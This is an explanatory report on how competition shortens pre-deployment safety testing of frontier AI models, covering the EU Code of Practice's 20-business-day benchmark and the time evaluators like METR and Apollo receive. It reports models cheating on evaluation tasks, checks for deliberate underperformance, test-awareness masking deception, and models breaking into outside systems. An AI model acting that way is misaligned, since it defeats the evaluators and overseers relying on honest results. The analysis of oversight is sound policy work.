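# Proposals to protect pre-deployment testing time from competitive pressure

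## Why competition shortens testing, and four ways to protect the time

In pre-deployment testing, an AI developer, sometimes with outside help, examines a new model before releasing it. This matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Testers check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives or cheats, and whether its safeguards against misuse hold up under attack. This work takes time and can delay the release. Governments, researchers and some developers have therefore proposed ways to protect testing from the pressure of a rival's launch, and have put a few into practice.

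### What testing involves

Anthropic described its own testing procedure in the February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a document published with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards.) Anthropic began testing during training, using several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points. It had removed the safeguards and the training to refuse harmful requests from some checkpoints, so that testers could see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking, so Anthropic counted the highest score any checkpoint reached. Specialist teams wrote up the findings, a separate internal team criticised their report, and outside experts gave their views. Two senior officers then decided how strict the safeguards had to be.

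Some of this work starts long before the model exists, because tests become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Evaluators then have to write harder tests and find out how hard they are. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, first timed human experts on the tasks they planned to give AI models. More staff can shorten this stage because experts can work in parallel, but more computing power barely speeds it up.

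The next task is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities through prompts, tools or further training. In one of Anthropic's tests, an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps) more than doubled the standard scaffold's score. Engineers and computing power both help, but nobody can be sure when the work is finished. A hurried test therefore makes the model look less capable than it is.

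Computing power helps most with running the tests. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists among its releases a platform for running evaluations in the cloud at massive scale, where a thousand short tasks can run at once. But more computing power does not shorten a task that keeps an AI agent busy for three days. The AI researcher annawang (2026) adds in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that short tests tend to miss some problems in more capable models, such as those involving swarms of agents, very long tasks or memory.

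People then have to interpret the results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), that review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Neither is visible in a raw score. AI can speed up the reading, but someone still has to decide what the findings mean. Uplift trials, in which people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, are limited by how fast people work, so recruiting more participants doesn't shorten them.

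Last, the developer repairs whatever safeguards failed and tests again. Extra resources help least at this stage, because the steps must happen in order and a second team cannot retest a repair until the first team has made it.

### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testing time fell from six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, to days for o3. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

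The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two complaints in the report that were about more than testing time. OpenAI was testing checkpoints that it then kept developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice. It had also promised to fine-tune its models, or train them further on specialised data, to check for misuse, but had done so only with older and weaker ones.

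OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same month, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with a "faster cadence" of releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. When the publication Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to that document.

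The reply is partly convincing. Automation does shorten several of the stages described above, so a drop from months to days does not prove an equal drop in the amount of testing, and GPT-4's six months may be an unusually long period to compare against. But greater efficiency does not address the complaint about fine-tuning, which concerned tests that OpenAI had not run on its newer models at all.

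Better evidence came ten months later in Anthropic's own system card for Opus 4.6, which disclosed that staff had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse results. Anthropic judged the risk small in this case, but warned that teams on compressed development schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It gave no figure in days, but the admission is credible because the company had little to gain by making it. It also bears on OpenAI's defence, because automation saves time but gives people something new to check.

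By the autumn of 2026, the two companies had both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents with misbehaving models (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and put off the first stage of training its next generation by at least six weeks. It meant to use the time for security, safeguards and alignment, not only for longer tests, but the delays show that a developer can choose to wait. They also give an idea of how much ground a developer could lose by waiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as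 Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### The race as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard account of why companies that want safe models test them less than they would like. Careful development takes time, and delay hurts a company if coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company trims its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to trim too. Once they all have, they stand roughly where they stood before, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem, since all the companies would be better off cooperating, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

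A safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 described the same pressure, writing that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

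Competition that hurts companies often benefits everyone else. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for companies, but customers pay less. Askell and colleagues argue that cutting testing short is different because much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who neither made it nor bought it. They argue that drug companies, which also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs.

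The argument assumes, as Askell and colleagues openly state, that coming first brings an advantage. In many industries the advantage is small, and late entrants do better by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Amodei's remark about six weeks suggests that at least one chief executive believes he is in such a case.

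### An illustration with two developers

Developers A and B each choose between long and short testing. In each cell, A's number comes first. The numbers are invented and stand for whatever the developers care about, such as profit, reputation and the safety of the outcome.

| | B tests long | B tests short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests long** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A tests short** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests long, A gets 6 by testing long and 8 by testing short. If B tests short, A gets 2 by testing long and 4 by testing short. Testing short is better for A by 2 whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both test short and get 4, when they could have had 6 each by testing long.

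One solution is a rule that forbids short testing, which leaves only the top left cell, where each developer gets 6. Another is to lower the payoff from short testing. If that payoff falls by 3, a developer that tests briefly gets 5 against a rival that tests long and 1 against a rival that also tests briefly. Long testing gives 6 and 2 in those cases, so it is now the better choice in both. Any reduction above 2 has this effect. At exactly 2 the developer is indifferent, and below 2 short testing is still the better choice.

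### Four measures

A minimum testing period uses the first approach. Under annawang's proposal, a developer could not use a new checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until at least a set number of calendar days after filing its fingerprint with an auditor. The number might start at 10 and rise to 90. The fingerprint identifies which version is being timed, so that a developer cannot start the count with an early checkpoint and then use a quite different one. Such a rule guarantees time for testing but cannot ensure that developers use it well. Methods for testing some dangers are also lacking. Cotra points out, for example, that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

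Early access for outside testers, private or governmental, protects testing time less directly. The developer may still hurry, but people who do not share its commercial interest have seen the model and may object. The effect of their objections on the developer depends on what they are free to say and whether anyone can act on it.

Developers could also agree among themselves not to gain a lead by testing less. A promise alone is weak because, as the table shows, a developer that is sure its rival will keep its word still gets 8 by breaking its own. An agreement needs some means of checking and some consequence for cheating. It also needs to be legal, and a joint decision by competitors to release later may not be. Proposals for coordinated pausing, in which developers would stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, face the same difficulty. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the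 Frontier* (2026) that coordination would provide more time without any company losing its commercial position, but concedes that some forms of it would need government support.

Disclosure, the fourth measure, means publishing how long testing lasted and what it covered. It works only if someone reacts to what is published. Customers are poorly placed to do so because they can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects more from job candidates. He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible where talent is scarce. It is unclear whether the effect is strong enough to justify more than the 2 in the table.

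### Floors and ceilings

A rule that specifies a number of days for testing can set a minimum or a maximum. A developer that stops after five days violates a rule requiring "at least 30 days" but complies with one allowing "up to 30 days." Only a minimum rules out short testing. A maximum assures developers that a review will end, which may persuade them to accept one. In summaries, the European Union's benchmark of 20 business days and the American arrangement for government access up to 30 days before release can look like the same kind of rule with different lengths.

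### What the illustration leaves out

Real competition involves more than two developers. If five agree not to rush, a sixth can still gain by rushing, and it may gain more as more of its rivals hold back. But developers release models repeatedly, so a company that cuts corners on one release can expect its rivals to respond later. This favours cooperation, although Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a single round.

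A national floor on testing time does not bind foreign developers, and a company that dislikes it may move abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and endorses Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument holds as long as the US lead is longer than the delay those precautions cause.

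Waiting also hurts some developers more than others. A developer well ahead of the field loses little by waiting a month, while one level with a rival may lose its best customers. A penalty of 3 deters a company that gains 2 by hurrying, but not one that gains 5. Anthropic's own conduct shows how much it matters whether competitors have to wait too. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, but Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law that would also bind its competitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes this contrast from Reuters.

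Delay also does harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this harm in an economic model where a laboratory divides its computing power among improving its AI models, making them safe and serving customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts it to 51% without delaying any new capability. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point, under the best of the rules Gan tested. On those assumptions, extra time reduces the risk very little. But Gan's model is about dividing computing power, and several stages of testing are limited by people's time instead.

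## The European Union's 20-business-day benchmark

A European Union code of practice gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of the human time that testing takes. Developers sign the code voluntarily, but a binding law, the AI Act, underlies it. How binding the 20-day figure is depends on how the two documents relate.

### From the AI Act to the Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, such as to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure,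 but it does not specify how long testing must last.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the testing duties in detail. Independent experts released the Code on 10 July 2025, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the drafting groups. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, uses the Code to judge whether signatories comply with the AI Act.

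The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that a developer that signs the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty. A signatory can point to the Code when the Commission asks how it meets Article 55, whereas other developers have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But it can still take enforcement action against a signatory, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a signatory gave its testers 15 days, the Commission could not fine it for that alone and would have to show that its testing fell short of Article 55.

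Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing provisions. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta and the Chinese companies must still obey Article 55 when they offer models it covers in Europe, but they have made no commitment that includes the 20-business-day benchmark.

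### What Appendix 3.4 requires

Under Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, a developer must give the teams that test its model suitable access to it, if possible including a version with few or no safeguards, along with computing power, staff and engineering support. The teams must also have enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, but the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what would be suitable for most risks and methods.

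The duty is to provide appropriate time, and the 20 days are an example. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can therefore comply by allowing 12 days for a familiar automated test if that is enough, but may fall short by allowing 20 days for a new kind of trial with human participants, because the example covers only "most" risks and methods.

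The words "at least" normally introduce a minimum, so they are odd inside an example. The most natural reading is that the figure is a default, so 20 days or more will usually be acceptable for an ordinary test and anything less needs a reason. The figure still has some practical value, because signatories must keep a record of their key decisions on risk and show it to the AI Office on request. A developer that routinely allows five days would have to explain why.

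Other time limits in the same chapter are much firmer, which suggests that the drafters chose the softer wording on purpose.

| Subject | Figure | How the Code uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the developer's safety framework | Two weeks before release | Deadline |
| First report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Two days | Deadline, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Holding back findings that external evaluators make after release | 30 business days | Maximum, with an exception for dangerous disclosures |
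| Time for a team to carry out its tests | At least 20 business days | Example |
| Public call to find an external evaluator | 20 business days | Example |

The Code also does not specify when the 20 days begin. Designing a test counts towards them, and developers often design tests before a model exists. A developer could spend 15 days preparing, test the finished model for five days and claim to have followed the example. annawang's proposal for a waiting period would make this harder by starting the count when the developer freezes the model.

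The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testing for them one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 80 business days, or 16 weeks. But nothing in Appendix 3.4 prevents four teams from working in parallel and finishing in four weeks.

The benchmark also covers only EU releases, because the full assessment must come before the developer places the model on the market, which in the AI Act means the EU market. A developer in a hurry could launch the model in the United States first and release it in the EU later. That makes the benchmark easier to follow, but the testing might not protect anyone outside Europe from a premature release.

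### A worked example

Suppose a developer freezes a checkpoint on Monday 2 March 2026 and its test team starts work that day. The twentieth business day is Friday 27 March, so the team has four working weeks. It might spend the first week adapting and debugging its tests, the next two running them and the last one analysing the results.

The Code does not define "business day", so the end date can shift slightly. A team in Dublin, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, would not count Tuesday 17 March, St Patrick's Day, and would finish on Monday 30 March. The EU's general rule for counting time limits excludes the day of the triggering event and would give the same date.

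The four weeks do not include time to fix problems. If the tests show unacceptable risks, the developer has to improve its safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, so such a result on 27 March should postpone the release.

Now suppose that on Wednesday 18 March, in the third week, the developer trains the model further and it gets better at hacking. The Code has no rule that restarts the count. The developer must complete a full assessment before release, but it need not repeat any part of an earlier one that is "still appropriate". Results on biological weapons may carry over if the extra training has not affected the relevant abilities. The hacking results are out of date, so the cyber team needs appropriate time to test again. Another 20 business days from 18 March would end on Tuesday 14 April, or on Thursday 16 April where Good Friday and Easter Monday are holidays.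 If the developer decides that a shorter retest is enough, it may still be able to release the model in March.

The Code is more explicit about changes to a model already on sale. A developer that deliberately makes a material change, for example through further training, must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version. The Code has no such clear trigger for a new assessment before the first release, and the developer makes the first judgement about how much a change matters. In the example, classifying the change as minor saves the developer more than two weeks.

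OpenAI defended its testing of unfinished checkpoints in 2025 by saying that they were nearly identical to the final models. If true, this would be a good defence under the Code, because the earlier results would still be appropriate. It would fail if the final model were noticeably more capable, since the Code's definition of a "model" generally includes its most advanced versions.

### External evaluators and the two exemptions

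Appendix 3.5 requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and no financial dependence on the developer. The developer must give them adequate time under Appendix 3.4, so the example of 20 business days applies to them too. That would be a large improvement for evaluators used to getting only days. These tests are part of the assessment before release, so testing after release does not meet the duty.

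A developer can skip external testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.

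This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and a model with a clear advance in dangerous capabilities should fail the comparison. The weak point is the benchmarks, because two models near the top of a test that has become too easy can look equally capable when they are not. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error, so a developer that relied on such a test would be breaking its commitment, but the developer chooses the benchmarks itself. Small permitted gains could also add up over several releases if each new model became the reference for the next, which the Code does not clearly rule out.

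The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. To qualify, the developer must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. In the example above, a call that opened on Monday 2 February would have closed on Friday 27 February, just in time for testing to begin. If the search fails, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to postpone the release until an evaluator becomes free.

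How often developers can use this exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says the proposal was received positively but raised some concerns. Clear scores would make it harder to overlook a suitable evaluator, but very strict scoring could make the exemption easier to use, because a developer might find nobody with a high enough score.

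### Drafts and lobbying

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a short paper in the German parliament's lobby register, is the best evidence of what industry disliked about the testing provisions. It has no named author, but the register lists it under Microsoft's entry for its work on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

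The second draft called on developers to give external evaluators, on request, "sufficient time", engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers gave selected assessors access under strict conditions. It wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. Such scrutiny is useful but cannot find a problem before users have the model. Microsoft objected to the duty itself and did not mention a number of days.

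Microsoft also opposed a provision that would have committed developers to a specific percentage of engineering hours. It argued that this would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The argument has some merit, since hours worked are a poor measure of how well a developer has tested a model. It is weaker for trials with human participants, which automation barely shortens.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, dropped the performance indicators that had accompanied the commitments and indicated that they were not expected in the final version either. Twelve digital industry associations called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step" and complained about its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

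The final text gives evaluators "adequate" time and access and requires "adequate" engineering budgets, without specifying a percentage. Microsoft thus got some of what it wanted, but not the removal of external testing before release. How much its paper contributed is hard to say, because other companies were also lobbying. Google's entry in the German register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), lists six papers on the Code between October 2024 and February 2025, one of them 102 pages long.

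Reactions to the final version were mixed. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed its "additional flexibility". The German digital association Bitkom (2025) thought the Code was simpler than the early drafts but still wanted changes to its broad and vaguely worded assessment duties. A fixed minimum would have been clearer but less flexible than the 20-day example, which gives developers a number to plan around but lets them argue for a smaller one.

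### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million. That might outweigh the profit from releasing a few weeks early, provided the Commission could detect the shortcut and prove an infringement. It has few people to do so, as the AI Office's evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

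The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies.

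By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests from the EU AI Office after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

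None of these accounts mentions the 20 days or indicates whether any developer has met the benchmark. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe the resources its testers received, but the public version is only a summary and need not include that description. Anthropic, a signatory, gave no figure in days when it admitted to time pressure in testing Opus 4.6, so outsiders cannot compare its schedule with the Code's benchmark. The AI Office may receive the report as late as the day of release, and it can agree to take a short interim version first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Any finding that testing was too short is therefore likely to come when the model is already in use.

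Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers do not have to disclose that they made choices about matters such as when to stop testing. This is largely true of what the public sees, but too strong for signatories, which must record their key decisions for the AI Office. That requirement does not by itself ensure that the records are accurate. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calls for the means to verify those declarations.

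The European Commission could make the benchmark more precise without rewriting the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company manages risk and turns them into a checklist. Similar guidance on Appendix 3.4 could specify when the 20 days start and which tests need less time.

The AI Office is also considering having outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with access much like an employee's. They could then watch a model change from one checkpoint to the next, and their testing would depend much less on the date the model was frozen. In its November 2026 *Call for participants* for a workshop the following January, the European Commission asks experts how long such access should last and whether it should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

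## How much time independent evaluators get

Private evaluators have rarely had the 20 business days that the European Code gives as an example. For launches in 2025 and 2026 with published dates, most had one to three weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer either invites an evaluator or pays one, and controls the terms in both cases.

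Three organisations did the testing in the cases below. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Access at recent launches

Many of the dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It omits launches without a published duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. Most of the detail about METR's tests comes from METR's own reports.

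| Launch | Evaluator | Time | Version and access | Main limit on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | METR | None before release | Public model, no help from the developer | Results came about six weeks after release |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint, with some of OpenAI's own results | Only a preliminary set of tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Under a week | Pre-release version | Low deception might reflect the model's awareness of being tested |
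| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | More than one checkpoint, with the model's reasoning and written assurances | No like-for-like comparison of scaffolds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given in METR's report | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning | No robust measurement of ability |

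The clearest case of a lost assessment is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before launch, and has indicated that it had less. It gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. Anthropic released the model without the assessment and disclosed this in the system card.

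METR compared GPT-4.5 with earlier models in the week it had, and its findings agreed with OpenAI's. A week can therefore be enough to run existing tests on a model that behaves as expected, but it is much less useful when an evaluator has to invent a test.

OpenAI's system card gave the length of METR's work on o3 and o4-mini as 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". Both could be right if OpenAI was counting working days. The Financial Times reported that o3's testers had only days, which fits poorly with either figure, although some testers may have had more time than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, recorded that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted more than two weeks and at most three. SecureBio had eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. None of these periods reached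 20 business days.

METR had no time to test some models before their release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR tests models of this kind after release, so it could not warn anyone in time, though someone else may have tested them earlier. A late warning is also less useful for models like DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot take them back.

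### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR received its first checkpoint of this OpenAI programming model on Tuesday 4 November 2025. It gave its preliminary findings on Friday 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on Wednesday 19 November. METR therefore had to do most of its measurement in the first nine business days, with only two more full business days before the release. A testing period of 20 business days would have ended on Monday 1 December, or later if public holidays were excluded.

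The main test used 170 software tasks with estimated completion times for skilled people. METR measured the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR explained that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so more time with the model would have reduced it only if METR had also used that time to build more tasks.

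METR then looked for reasons why the figure might be too low:

- It read through many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It counted the model's cheating as success, which gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
- It tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own. Both seemed to do worse than METR's.
- It read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none.

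The last two results came with qualifications. METR said infrastructure problems kept it from running the other scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so it called that comparison preliminary. More time might have solved the problem. METR described its evidence on deliberate underperformance as weak and was less confident in its conclusion than it would have liked. That conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, unverified by METR, for instance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

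In its GPT-5 work, METR had assessed whether a model might sabotage its own developer. This time it covered only parts of that question, under the heading of tampering with evidence. It explained that the topic's boundaries were hard to define and that a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with OpenAI than it had so far. Only the scaffold comparison looks like something two more weeks could have fixed, since the other gaps came from limits on what METR could see.

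### AEF-1 and other proposals for a guaranteed window

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for their work. It states, as quoted by miclchen, that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to evaluate substantially novel systems. The European Code uses the same number, but AEF-1 gives it as an estimate of how long the work takes. The word "often" and the restriction to novel systems leave a developer plenty of room to offer less time.

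Evaluators apply the standard to themselves. SecureBio, which helped write it, asks developers for versions without safety filters, publishes how long it had access, and states publicly when that access was too limited for a proper assessment. Readers then know which results are weak, but the evaluator gets no more time, and it may worry that complaining too strongly will keep it from being invited back.

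In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access and propose at least 20 business days for the first two and more than 20 for the third. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They take the 20-day figure from the European Code and treat it as a minimum, which is firmer than the Code's wording. They also apply it to minor updates, where four weeks seems hard to justify if the evaluator already has working tests.

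They count the testing time up to the release and acknowledge that the model may change a good deal during it, but they do not propose restarting the count when it does. Restarting after every change would give the evaluator the full time with the version that users receive, but a developer that made small improvements every week could never launch. The European Code's approach, which lets results stand if a change has not affected them, would be a sensible compromise for outside evaluators too.

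To enforce access, Kalkar and colleagues propose licensed evaluators and an impartial arbitration authority whose decisions on disputes would be final and legally binding. A finding would apply only to the version tested, so an updated model would need a new review. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding what the evaluator asked for. Under that rule, Apollo's missing assessment of Opus 4.6 would have counted as a formal result of "insufficient evidence", but it would not have delayed the launch unless a law made release depend on the outcome.

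The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, prefers to leave more to its members. It describes outside assessments as something that firms carry out "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). This flexibility suits models that differ greatly in risk, but it lets a firm that wants to launch a model judge what is appropriate. A legal rule, such as the one Anthropic has proposed on evaluators' time, would leave less of that judgement to the firm.

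### When the final model arrives late

A developer may finish its model only days before launch. It then cannot give evaluators four weeks with the finished version without postponing the release, which competition discourages.

Evaluators already gain some time by starting on earlier checkpoints. If the final version is ready ten days before launch, for example, an evaluator could spend the previous three weeks adapting and debugging its tests on an earlier checkpoint, then use the ten days to repeat the important ones. This works well if the last stage of training changes the model little, but ten days may be too few if it changes the model a good deal. The evaluator also has to know what changed, and usually only the developer can tell it.

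METR took a different approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months if progress stayed on trend, and assessed whether even those models would be dangerous. Its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It judged that level too low for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on its own outside human control, the two dangers it was assessing. If such a forecast is right, it covers models that do not exist yet, so the exact date of the final checkpoint matters less.

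The next test of the forecast was inconclusive. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, two months after the date of the projection, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, within the forecast. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded, partly from other results OpenAI shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A forecast can save time at launch, but somebody has to be able to check it, and in this case the tests no longer gave a clear result.

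A proposal for rolling access would let evaluators start much earlier. It appears in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter, who had seen METR's work with Anthropic first-hand, suggested that once at least ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. The rule has no fixed testing period, and it applies again to each new version that spreads inside the company. Developers would enforce it on themselves through public agreements.

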